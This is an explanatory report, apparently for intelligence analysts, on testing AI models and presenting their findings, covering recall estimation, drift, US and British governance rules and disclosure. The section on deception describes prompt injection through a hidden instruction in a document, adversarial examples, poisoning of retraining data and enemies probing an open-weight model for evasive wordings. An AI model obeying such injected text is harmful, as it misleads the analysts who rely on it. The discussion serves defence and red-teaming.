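Analysts with time to read about 5,000 messages would choose a threshold of 0.5. If they feared an attack next week, they might borrow more readers and choose 0.3, which would find 12 more relevant messages but take another 250 hours. For routine background work, 0.7 would do. The choice depends on how much a missed message would matter, so the people responsible for the assessment should make it instead of accepting the vendor's default. The testers should then try the chosen threshold on new cases, because a threshold picked for its results on one set of cases usually does slightly worse on another.

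### Estimating what the model missed

Testers can measure recall on past cases because they already know which messages were relevant. With tonight's million messages, nobody knows.

The obvious check is to read some of the messages that the model discarded. Suppose the analysts read 3,000 of them at random, which takes 50 hours, and find nothing relevant. If a share p of the discarded messages is relevant, the chance of finding none in n readings is

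(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the discarded messages is relevant, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n messages is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent for a sample of 3,000. The model discarded about 995,000 messages, so if the sample contained no relevant messages, the model could still have missed up to about 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

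In the example the model missed only 20 relevant messages, but the analysts can't tell that from their sample, which had a 94 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the model had missed 1,000, the 180 it found would have been only 15 per cent of the relevant messages. To bring the upper limit down to 100 missed messages, the analysts would have to read 30,000 discarded messages and still find nothing relevant, which would take 500 hours.

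Testers can measure recall with much less work by planting messages they already know to be relevant. Suppose they add 50 to the pile and the model flags 45. The measured recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97. Planting 200 and finding 180 would narrow the interval to about 85 to 94. Software can count how many planted messages the model flagged, so nobody has to read them. The testers need to keep a list of the planted messages' serial numbers and remove every one afterwards, or one could end up in an assessment.

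The result applies only to messages that resemble the planted ones. In the earlier example, the model missed most of a new group's messages, and its true recall was 78 per cent. If the testers wrote all 50 planted messages in the style of the familiar groups, the model would find 47 or 48, and its recall would appear to be about 95 per cent. The best messages to plant are real ones obtained in another way, such as from a seized phone or a defector, because no earlier search had to find them.

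The analysts can also compare the model's results with the keyword search. Suppose the search finds 80 relevant messages and the model flags 72 of them. If the two methods miss messages independently, the model's recall is about 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. But the search and the model are rarely independent. Both tend to find plainly worded messages and miss obscure ones, so this estimate of recall is usually too high. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to worry about the model.

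### Drift and the 91 per cent finding

A model that passes its tests may fail them months later. The Turing report warns that machine-learning models have been shown to degrade over time in 91 per cent of cases. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather.

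Vela and colleagues found that models got worse in 91 per cent of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how much worse, and a small decline may be harmless. They did not test large language models, and nobody was trying to deceive the models they did test. They also distinguished the ageing of a model from drift in its data, whereas Hughes and colleagues attribute the decline to data that increasingly differs from what the model was trained on. If Vela and colleagues are right, an agency can't rely on monitoring the incoming data and has to keep measuring the model's errors. Their study is a good reason to expect decline, but an agency can't use it to predict when a particular model will stop being useful.

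Even a small rise in a sorting model's false-positive rate can matter, and an analyst wouldn't notice it from reading a few dozen messages.

To find out why results have changed, an agency can test the model each month on a fixed set of old cases and on a set of new ones. If results on the old cases change by more than they normally vary between runs, the model or its settings have changed, perhaps because the vendor replaced it. If only the results on new cases get worse, the material has probably changed. If the agency plants 50 messages a month and the model usually finds 45, a drop to 40 could easily be chance, but a drop to 30 almost certainly isn't. The agency should also retest whenever people have reason to communicate differently, such as when a war starts or a group changes its codes. It should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the model, because managers who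 depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it.

### Rare events, deception and framing

Some questions have too few past cases for a useful test. If an army has launched three surprise attacks in 30 years and the model would have predicted all three, its true recall could be from 29 to 100 per cent. Adding other armies' attacks would provide more cases, but they would resemble the present one less, and no formula determines how much resemblance is enough. Testers can instead test the model on part of the job. There may be hundreds of past reports about medical supplies, so they can measure how well the model extracts information about them. A good result would justify using the model to find blood deliveries, but not to forecast an attack.

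A test can overstate how well a model will perform against an enemy who adapts, because nobody wrote the test messages to defeat the model. Suppose an agency's test shows that a model finds 90 per cent of orders, a measure called recall. A group then downloads the same open-weight model and tries ten wordings of an order, each with a 10 per cent chance of being missed. If the chances are independent, the group has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one wording that works, which it can then use every day without changing the agency's test result.

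Some forms of deception, such as dummy tanks and false radio traffic, can fool people as well as models, but others work only on models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made changes to a photograph of a panda that were too small for a person to see, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in a document to treat that document as routine. An enemy can also corrupt the data that the agency uses for retraining. If an army sends blood supplies to the front during several harmless exercises, a model retrained on them may give little weight to a similar delivery before a real attack.

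Hughes and colleagues recommend adversarial training, in which developers include misleading examples so that the model learns to handle them. This helps most against tricks that developers have already thought of, so an agency can also ask a red team, people whose job is to attack the model, to look for new ones. Even if the red team finds none, a hostile service with more time and money might, so an analyst shouldn't base a critical judgement solely on one model that an enemy has reason to deceive.

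A model may also behave differently depending on how a user frames the task, as Allen and Peterson found when users asked for a particular result. Testers should therefore use the prompts that analysts use at work, and mix test cases into ordinary jobs so that nothing identifies them as tests.

### Directive 505 and the 2024 framework

Intelligence Community Directive 505 requires American intelligence agencies to do much of this. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The table shows what the directive requires and what it leaves open.

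| Subject | What each agency must do | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Evaluate and approve each proposal to use or reuse an AI system, and make sure it suits the use | How accurate the system must be |
| Testing | Test for unexpected changes in performance | How often, if testing isn't continuous |
| Audit | Audit its AI periodically and let its staff verify the results | Whether anyone outside the agency checks |
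| Registry | Register every model in a central inventory that other agencies can search | What an entry must contain |
| Waivers | Report any waiver of the minimum risk practices within three days | When a waiver is justified |

An agency must also give 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI if the change could seriously harm another agency's work. This helps an all-source analyst who receives reports that other agencies' models have already processed. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. The directive mostly exempts free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

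A model approved for a use may still need testing for a particular question. An agency might approve a model to summarise military reports, and an analyst might then use it on reports from an army whose jargon is new to the model. The approval would still be valid, but nobody would have established context assurance, so the analyst would need to test the model on some of that army's reports herself.

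Directive 505 appears to be still in force. ODNI amended it after President Trump's January 2025 orders ended federal diversity programmes, and it was still on ODNI's list of directives in July 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list marks another document as rescinded, but not Directive 505.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) is almost certainly no longer in force. It accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, covered AI in national security systems, and provided for agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses and to train the people responsible for them. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It did not name the framework, but that phrase very probably covers it, because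 Directive 505 describes the framework as Memorandum 25's companion document. The intelligence agencies' official *AI Ethics* page still listed the framework in July, which is more likely to be an oversight than evidence that it survived.

This leaves a gap in Directive 505, which took its minimum risk practices from the two rescinded documents. An agency could argue that the practices still apply because the directive adopted them, or that they lapsed with the documents. President Trump's memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120, and required agencies to update their rules to match. Both deadlines had passed by the end of October 2026. Some of the testing methods may be classified, so an analyst should ask her agency which rules it now applies.

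The new memorandum retains testing. It requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required "without failure, under given conditions", and robust, which includes working outside the conditions its makers intended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while the new approach has the national security agencies test them and makes assurance a term of the contract. In-house testers have the advantage of being able to use secret material that resembles the analyst's own, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the tests are any good.

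Congress imposed some duties by law, and a president can't rescind those. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the statute, which requires the director to set policies on when agencies should retrain or retire a model, what documents auditors should receive, and when to test for vulnerability to attack. In December 2025 Congress also required testing standards "in proportion to risk" and told every agency to track how its AI performs. The statute lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses that need benchmarks. People can check all three against the original recording or image, so the law is most specific where testing is easiest. It doesn't mention forecasts or judgements about a government's intentions.

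Directive 505 puts the intelligence community's chief AI officer in charge of the registry and requires agencies to report their waivers to that officer. In July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A bill that the House intelligence committee had just passed would establish the post in law. If the post is vacant, an agency could report its waivers as required without anyone outside the agency reading them.

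### Britain's two-tier proposal

When the Turing report appeared in April 2024, the British intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards and no process for accrediting AI systems. Senior officials who took part in the report's exercise wanted an accreditation process. Hughes and colleagues quote a participant who called "authoritative statements on the potential strengths and limitations of particular models" essential.

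One proposal is to accredit systems in two tiers. A central programme would check that each system met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its record listed known biases and what developers had done about them. Each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether the system suited a specific problem, using a process that the central programme had accredited. PHIA would help write the principles, and technical experts from across government would do the testing.

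There is no public sign that Britain has set up this programme, though the agencies could have done so in secret. The division of work is good because a central team can check a model's security once for every desk. Analysts who follow a particular army can then test whether the model interprets that army's slang correctly, which the central team can't judge.

Each body in the local tier could approve kinds of question in advance and state the conditions, such as "Russian-language military radio, recorded since 2024, for sorting only". The analyst with forty thousand reports would then only need to check that her question met the conditions, and perhaps plant a few messages as a final test. She has to finish by morning, so the local tier would fail if it considered questions only at monthly meetings.

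### Whether approval delays useful tools

President Trump's memorandum states the main objection to all this, which is that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that Memorandum 25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Neither document gives an example of a tool that came too late or a figure for the months agencies lost. But Ratcliffe's account of CIA security assessments that took at least nine months suggests that the problem is real. In March 2026 ODNI was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up adoption and setting up a shared repository of authorisations, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

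Analysts can estimate what they lose by waiting for a model to be approved. In the example of a million messages, analysts using the keyword search find fewer than half as many relevant messages as they would with the model. But they can't know this without testing the model, which might flag so many irrelevant messages that using it would make the agency's work worse. Measuring the false-positive rate and planting 50 messages should take a few days at most, so testing a sorting model doesn't justify a nine-month delay. Checking that nobody has tampered with the model may take longer.

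Removing rules doesn't always speed up testing and approval. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect civil liberties, whereas the 2024 framework set out concrete steps. EPIC is concerned with rights, but the same problem applies to accuracy. Without agreed steps, each agency has to invent its own and has less reason to trust another's results. A shared repository could prevent some of this duplication, as long as agencies don't mistake another agency's security approval for evidence that the model suits their question.

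The objection is strongest against giving every use the same scrutiny. A model used only to choose what an analyst reads first needs a short test, while one whose estimate will reach a minister needs a long one, and Congress's phrase about proportion to risk allows for this. Agencies can also start trials early, because Directive 505 exempts tests that help an agency decide whether to acquire a model, as long as nobody uses the model in operations. That condition would be awkward if a model on trial flagged a message about an imminent attack. A sensible rule would let the analyst read the message, check where it came from, and cite it as she would any other.

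## Presenting AI-based findings to decision-makers

Even a well-tested model may be the wrong choice if the analyst can't tell decision-makers what its findings are based on. A minister who doesn't know how far to trust a finding may ignore a real warning or order drastic action because of a false one. The main public evidence on how senior officials react to AI-based findings comes from an exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran in January 2024.

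### Sixteen officials and a fictional election

In the exercise, 16 senior officials from British departments and agencies faced a simulated crisis about election security. The officials received assessments based on the output of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The researchers had invented the classifier and its outputs, though such a system was technically plausible. They wanted to learn how much technical detail officials need before relying on AI in a high-stakes decision.

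The officials questioned the AI findings much harder than they usually question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret and asked for supporting evidence from sources people could understand. A minority also asked where the system had worked before, how experts had evaluated it and how its developers had trained it.

They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They thought a finding could trigger an investigation and show where to look next, but could not justify high-stakes action by itself. On that view, a classifier's output might be enough reason to investigate a network of suspicious social media accounts, but not to accuse a foreign government of running it.

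Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide anything. Another said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". The group regarded the technical expert in the room as essential.

This is one small exercise. The officials talked as a group, so their 16 reactions were not independent, and a few confident speakers may have swayed the rest. Hughes and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. An official who knows the subject is trust in AI may well ask more sceptical questions than usual. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise can't separate distrust of AI from caution about an unfamiliar case.

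The exercise also can't show whether the officials' caution was wise, because the election was fictional and there was no right answer to compare with their decisions. In a real crisis, waiting for corroboration delays decisions. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar, and nearly three years have passed since the exercise. It is still useful evidence of what officials say they need.

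### The Probability Yardstick and confidence ratings

British analysts tell their readers how likely each key judgement is to be true and how sound its basis is. They express likelihood with the Probability Yardstick, which PHIA divides into seven ranges.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
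| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would make them look too precise. The percentage ranges for its terms have gaps between them, so no term covers 77 per cent or exactly 50 per cent.

Analysts rate the basis for a judgement with an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. This rating is separate from likelihood. Someone who has examined a die and found it fair can say with high confidence that it is highly unlikely to show a six, since the chance is about 17 per cent, while someone who has never seen the die might give the same answer with low confidence. Analysts add a short statement to the rating that explains where the remaining doubt comes from, how it affects the judgement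 and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

Suppose a model estimates an 80 per cent chance that troops will stay in the field after an exercise ends. An analyst who copied that figure into the Yardstick would write "highly likely". But in the invented calibration test described earlier, troops stayed in only 11 of the 20 past cases with that estimate, or 55 per cent. If she has no other evidence, she should write something like this:

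> The troops are likely to stay in the field. Our confidence is low because this judgement rests mainly on an AI model that has overestimated this chance in similar cases, and we have only 20 such cases to judge it by. Satellite images due on Friday should raise our confidence.

A minister can understand this without knowing what calibration is.

PHIA's reason for avoiding numbers is weaker when a model has a long track record on the same kind of question. If a navy should move its ships out of port whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2 per cent, it needs the number, because "remote chance" covers both 1 per cent and 4 per cent.

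### From many measures to one rating

An analyst may receive a dozen technical measures of a model. Hughes and colleagues propose that she first reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, and then combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". She would use this rating to help choose the Yardstick term and write the confidence statement.

Analysts have good reasons to simplify AI-based findings for officials, who have little time and usually take confidence ratings at face value. One interviewee thought a report had gone wrong if it "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". Analysts already simplify for human sources too; a minister doesn't see an agent's whole file.

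An invented example shows what the single rating leaves out. Two models judge whether a report describes real preparations for war, and testers try each on 500 reports that do and 500 that don't. Hughes and colleagues don't give a formula for combining accuracy and consistency, so suppose the agency rates a model "high" if it is at least 85 per cent accurate and its monthly accuracy stays within a five-point band.

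| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real preparations found | 495 of 500 | 405 of 500 |
| False alarms | 95 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Monthly accuracy over the past year | 88–92% | 88–92% |
| Statistical confidence | High | High |
| Chance that a "yes" is right | 37% | 90% |
| Chance that a "no" is wrong | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that one in ten reports in daily use describes real preparations. At that rate, a "yes" from model A is probably wrong, while a "yes" from model B is very probably right. The two models have the same rating because accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A minister deciding whether to mobilise needs to know which error the model tends to make.

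The rating also combines likelihood and confidence, which PHIA keeps separate. In the troops example, the model's past overestimates were a reason to lower the likelihood from "highly likely" to "likely", and the small number of cases was a reason to lower the confidence. An analyst who saw only a "low" rating would not know which to change, or by how much. Past consistency can also mislead her, because a model that was consistent through a year of peace may fail in the first week of a war.

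The single rating may suit the minister, but the analyst should use the full figures while deciding what to write. She can then describe the most important error in the confidence statement, for example by writing that the model raises many false alarms. PHIA already requires that statement, so analysts don't need a new form.

### When to disclose the use of AI

Intelligence professionals disagree about when to tell readers that AI played a part. Hughes and colleagues say it depends on how much the AI influenced the judgement. Where its role was minor, such as helping to corroborate a source, mentioning it could distract a busy official. The case for telling the reader is much stronger if an error in the output could invalidate the whole assessment. Participants in their research generally thought that most final products need no more than a statement that AI was used, because the analyst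 is responsible for evaluating the model.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Directive 505, requires U.S. intelligence agencies to tell people who receive intelligence data when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it, for example with a watermark. Agencies may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive also keeps staff responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI.

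The two approaches would often lead to the same result, but "substantially" leaves room for argument. The table applies both to the army exercise.

| Use of AI | Hughes and colleagues | Directive 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grammar of a draft | No label | Probably no notice |
| Translating a sentence that the judgement relies on | Label | Notice |
| Choosing which 60 of 40,000 reports the analyst reads | Depends on how far the choice shaped the judgement | Arguable |
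| Supplying the estimate of 80 per cent | Label | Notice |

Pfaff, who worries that AI shapes how analysts frame a problem, asks for more than either. She wants analysts to distinguish AI contributions from human ones and describe their prompts. This would help a reviewer, but the boundary is often unclear. Suppose a model suggests six explanations for the exercise, and the analyst rejects five, rewrites the sixth and then finds evidence for it. No sentence in her assessment came from the model, but the model's suggestions shaped her search. Marking up the text also wouldn't reveal an explanation that neither the analyst nor the model considered.

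Some of the disagreement arises because these rules serve different readers. A reviewer needs the prompts and outputs, which the analyst can keep in the audit file. An all-source analyst who receives another agency's summary needs to know that a model wrote it, so she can ask for the original. The minister needs to know that AI was used if an error in its output could change the judgement. The analyst should therefore disclose that a model chose the 60 reports, because it may have left out one that contradicts the judgement. One sentence is enough: "An AI model selected the reports behind this assessment, and we have checked only a small sample of those it left out."

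Directive 505's exemption for free public tools extends to the duty to notify, so the directive would not require an analyst who used a free chatbot to tell her readers. This is an odd gap, because her agency may know less about that chatbot than about its own tools.

The duty to give notice has probably survived the change of policy in Washington. In June 2026 the White House rescinded documents that the directive's risk practices depended on, but the notice rule doesn't refer to them. The rule could still change. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, warns that all the community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

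### Citing a model as a source

ICS 206-01, the American citation standard of December 2024, closes part of that gap because it covers AI tools that analysts use on public and commercial material. MeriTalk reported that it applies to all-source products as well as those based only on open sources. The previous version, from 2017, did not mention AI.

Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a guide for practitioners, lists what an analyst should record when citing an AI tool: its name, version and settings, the origin of its training data, and measures of performance such as precision and recall. According to Pangea Research, which also explains the standard to practitioners, ICS 206–01 treats an AI tool as a source. Just as analysts describe a human source's access, reliability and limitations, they describe a model's training data, accuracy and known faults.

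The comparison is helpful, but an analyst who uses a commercial model will often have to write "unknown" for the training data. She should do so, so that the reader knows the model may not be independent of the assessment's other sources.

Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence tools, gives a sample description of a generative AI source. It names an imaginary platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. That is better than "AI was used", but the same prompt might produce a different report in a later version of the platform, so the analyst should also record the version and save the output. A chatbot's answer can change faster than most web pages, and ICS 206-01 already requires agencies to keep, for at least a year after a product appears, a record of any fast-changing public or commercial source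 that shaped its conclusions.

If a data provider is not the original source, the standard also requires the citation to show this, along with who owns the original and what the provider changed. The same practice would help with secret material, such as the two summaries of the agent's report on the blood delivery.

Britain has published less. In April 2024 Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA write guidance on AI, including standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for disclosure. PHIA's current explanation of uncertainty, published eleven months later, doesn't mention AI. PHIA may have issued guidance inside government, but outsiders can't tell whether British analysts have a common rule.

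*Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from IALEIA, an international association of law enforcement analysts, accepts AI as a legitimate tool if people oversee it and document its limitations. It also requires that others be able to trace the data, reproduce the work and audit it. Under its attribution rule, analysts should separate public information, restricted information, and the judgement of "analysts or other professionals". A model's estimate of 80 per cent doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and an analyst who labelled it as information would make the model's judgement look like a fact.

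### How readers over-weight or dismiss a labelled finding

Labeling a finding as AI-based can lead decision-makers to give it too much weight or too little. Hughes and colleagues describe a decision-maker who reads an AI-enriched report of an imminent attack and still expects one after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for later estimates to stay close to the first. Hughes and colleagues also describe an official who disregards a sound finding because a different AI system has recently failed in public. One of their interviewees feared that detailed information about a tool could lead officials to rely on it too heavily and discard other sources.

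Readers can count a finding twice when it is labelled as AI-based. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent based on her other evidence, and a model's finding properly raises her estimate to 60. She reports that an attack is "likely" and adds that an AI model also found signs of preparation. The word "also" makes the finding look like extra support, although her estimate already includes it. A minister who raises the odds again by the same factor will reach 77 per cent. If he distrusts AI, he may instead reject the whole assessment, including the other evidence that supported 40 per cent by itself.

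The analyst can prevent both errors by giving her judgement with and without the AI finding. She might write that an attack is likely, and that without the AI finding she would call it a realistic possibility. The minister can then see how much the judgement depends on the AI finding, and he still has an assessment to use if he chooses to ignore it.

Polished graphics add to the risk that decision-makers will give AI-based findings too much weight. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell of two planning organisations in the western United States. Both used the same AI simulation to predict the effects of policies 20 years ahead. One showed the public detailed three-dimensional graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Its audiences came to treat the predictions as reality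 and saw little need for the planners' advice. The other limited the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the model as one aid among several. Its audiences continued to see the future as uncertain.

The study draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, but the two organisations it compares may differ in many ways besides their graphics, and neither did intelligence work. The lesson still seems sound for an analyst who wants to show a minister an animated map of a predicted invasion. The map would show every brigade's route equally sharply, whether the model had strong evidence for it or almost none.

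Telling readers how well a model has been tested may help, but only if they take it into account, as the West Point cadets did and the public mostly did not. The words "AI was used" alone give even a well-informed reader no reason to trust the finding more or less.

### Layers of technical detail

Because the officials in the election exercise wanted very different amounts of information, Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting it in layers. The assessment itself should always make sense to a reader without technical knowledge. Readers who want more should be able to ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. Before a high-stakes meeting in which the decision rests on AI, officials could also request a short briefing from an expert from the government's network of scientific advisers.

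This plan is weak because the people who most need a warning may be the least likely to ask for it. An official who knows what a false-positive rate is will turn to the annex, but the participant who knew too little about AI to decide probably wouldn't. Any limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the assessment, in plain words, and the annex should hold only supporting detail. For example, analysts might write in the main text that most of model A's alarms turn out to be false, and put the test results and the threshold in the annex.

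Plain words matter because senior politicians may find statistics difficult. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled to understand key terms and graphs, and that scientific advisers elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their own leaders. Those leaders had months of briefings on one subject, whereas a minister facing a possible attack may have only ten minutes.

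Hughes and colleagues also recommend basic training for decision-makers, partly to build their trust in AI-enriched assessments. More trust is the wrong goal if the model is poor. A short course may also raise ministers' trust without improving their judgement, just as it might for analysts. A more useful course would show ministers ten past findings from a real system, some of them wrong, and ask which they would have acted on and what they would have asked first.

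The expert briefing is probably the best of these ideas, because officials can ask questions, which they can't do with an annex. The expert should not come from the team that built the model, and the chair should invite questions from those who know least, since technical participants dominated the exercise. Hughes and colleagues would make the briefing optional and expect it to become unnecessary as officials grow used to AI, but a minister who is familiar with chatbots still won't know how often a particular model has been wrong about a particular army.

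## Weighing the choice in four worked cases

An analyst has to choose a method before she has any findings. She can choose more carefully by writing down how often each method is likely to fail and how serious each failure would be. The procedure below is invented for illustration, and no agency prescribes it. It compares four options: working by hand, using an explainable method such as a documented search, using a black-box model whose output people check, and using a black-box model alone.

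She starts by dropping any option that the law or her agency's standards forbid. For each of the others she calculates

expected loss = (chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (chance of a false finding × cost of a false finding) + cost of delay

Suppose a method has a 10 per cent chance of missing an attack and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the analyst assigns a loss of 100 points to a miss, 20 to a false alarm and 2 to the delay, the expected loss is 10 + 1 + 2, or 13 points. The size of a point doesn't matter, because she only needs to know which option has the lowest expected loss.

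### Errors that remain after checking

Opacity has no term of its own in this formula. It matters mainly because it makes errors harder to catch. If a method errs at rate e and checks catch a share d of the errors, the share of outputs that are still wrong is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose a black-box model errs 5 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 30 per cent of its errors, so 3.5 per cent of its outputs are still wrong after review. An explainable method errs 8 per cent of the time, but reviewers can follow its steps and catch 80 per cent of its errors, which leaves 1.6 per cent. The explainable method is therefore safer, even though it is less accurate before review. If reviewers still caught only 30 per cent of the black box's errors, it would need an error rate below about 2.3 per cent (1.6 / 0.7) to be the safer choice.

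Modest changes to the inputs reverse the result.

| Inputs | Errors left by the black box | Errors left by the explainable method |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Reviewers can compare each black-box output with its source, and catch 80% of errors | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| The explainable method errs 20% of the time because people avoid its search terms | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| A newer black box errs 2% of the time | 1.4% | 1.6% |
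| Reviewers also spoil 2% of each method's right answers | 5.4% | 3.4% |

An analyst may know the model's error rate, e, from a test, if her question has enough past cases. She rarely knows d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, because few agencies plant errors in a model's output and count how many their reviewers find. She also rarely knows whether the errors that reviewers miss are harmless.

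*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contains the closest published match to this calculation. In its model, a worker who catches an AI error redoes the task and may also get it wrong. If she is right with probability q, the share of errors left is e × (1 − d × q). With q at 90 per cent, that share would be 3.7 per cent for the black box in the first row and 2.2 per cent for the explainable method.

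Huang and colleagues also show how to infer d from ordinary records. They used data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients alone and, at least two weeks apart, with an AI's help. The clinician alone was right in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The share of AI errors that the clinician caught is then

(15/38 − 14/38) / (24/38 × 17/38) ≈ 9%

This estimate depends on a single extra correct case, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration. An agency with several hundred cases could use the same formula, provided its reviewers rarely change right answers to wrong ones. The clinician worked about a third faster with the AI than without it, but got two fewer cases right.

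### Whose costs to count

That trade might suit a busy clinician better than it suits the hospital. Huang and colleagues argue that people can rationally check too little, because they do the work of checking while their institution bears most of the harm from errors.

In the paper's numerical example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. The worker values a success 14 points more than a failure, so she loses 1.4 points on average by handing the task to the AI without checking. If she is poor at checking, she will hand it over whenever doing it herself would take more than 1.4 points of effort. The institution values a success 26 points more than a failure, so it loses 2.6 points on average. It counts only 30 per cent of her effort as its own loss, and her effort never exceeds 5 points, so delegation saves it at most 1.5. Unchecked delegation therefore always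 harms the institution, even when it helps the worker.

In the basic model, a small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from doing every task herself to delegating every task unchecked. Overrating the AI makes this more likely. The result is theoretical, but it gives agencies a reason to remeasure d after each upgrade. It also means that an analyst should include the consequences for the country in the formula, since the time she saves is only a small part of them.

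### Research on handing cases to people

Computer scientists study a similar choice under the name "learning to defer". According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, in which a system includes a human expert's decisions in the loss it tries to minimise. When all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to give a case to the expert if she is more likely than the model to be right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee for consulting the expert, which is worth paying when the expected reduction in loss exceeds it. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, an analyst is right 90 per cent of the time, and each error adds a loss of 50 points, asking the analyst saves 5 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the fee for her time is less than 5 points.

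The rule is hard to follow when the person has information the system lacks. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that no system can then guarantee the correct choice between the person and the model. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on one kind of report. The analyst is right 95 per cent of the time when she knows the source and 55 per cent when she doesn't, and she knows half the sources. Her average is 75 per cent, so a system that lacks information about which sources she knows will always choose the model. If she took the reports whose sources she knows and the model took the rest, accuracy would rise from 80 to 87.5 per cent.

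For such cases, Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining the two judgements over picking one. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which deferring to either the expert or the model yields 50 per cent accuracy, while a predictor that uses the information both have does better. But when Nalisnick and colleagues tested a standard formula for combining judgements on almost 29,000 image classifications by 145 people, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined result. The people and the model had seen the same pictures, so the formula could count the same evidence twice. The same risk arises when an analyst and a model have read the same reports.

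### Sorting a million messages

The next table gives the expected loss for each option in four cases. All the probabilities and losses are invented. Each case has its own unit, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Case | No AI | Explainable method | Black box with checks | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a million messages | 4,063 | 2,483 | **603** | 10,400 |
| Spotting troop movements overnight | 8.2 | 6.7 | **1.4** | 11.0 |
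| Sixty reports | **5.0** | 16.3 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Attributing sabotage | 74 | **54** | 64 | 85 |

The first case uses the earlier example of 200 relevant messages in a million and measures losses in hours of work. Missing a relevant message counts as a loss of 20 hours, and letting an irrelevant one into the assessment counts as a loss of two. The analysts read 5,000 messages in 83 hours and correctly judge whether each is relevant. They miss 199 relevant messages if they choose what to read at random, 120 if they use the keyword search and 26 if they use the model. If everything the model flags goes into the assessment unread, only 20 relevant messages are missed, but about 5,000 irrelevant ones get in.

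The verdict is to use the black box and have analysts read the messages it flags. Opacity does little harm here, because an analyst can judge a message without knowing why the model flagged it. Reading the flagged messages catches nearly every false alarm but none of the misses, so d is close to 100 per cent for false alarms and zero for misses. An analyst who used a single figure for both would misjudge the model.

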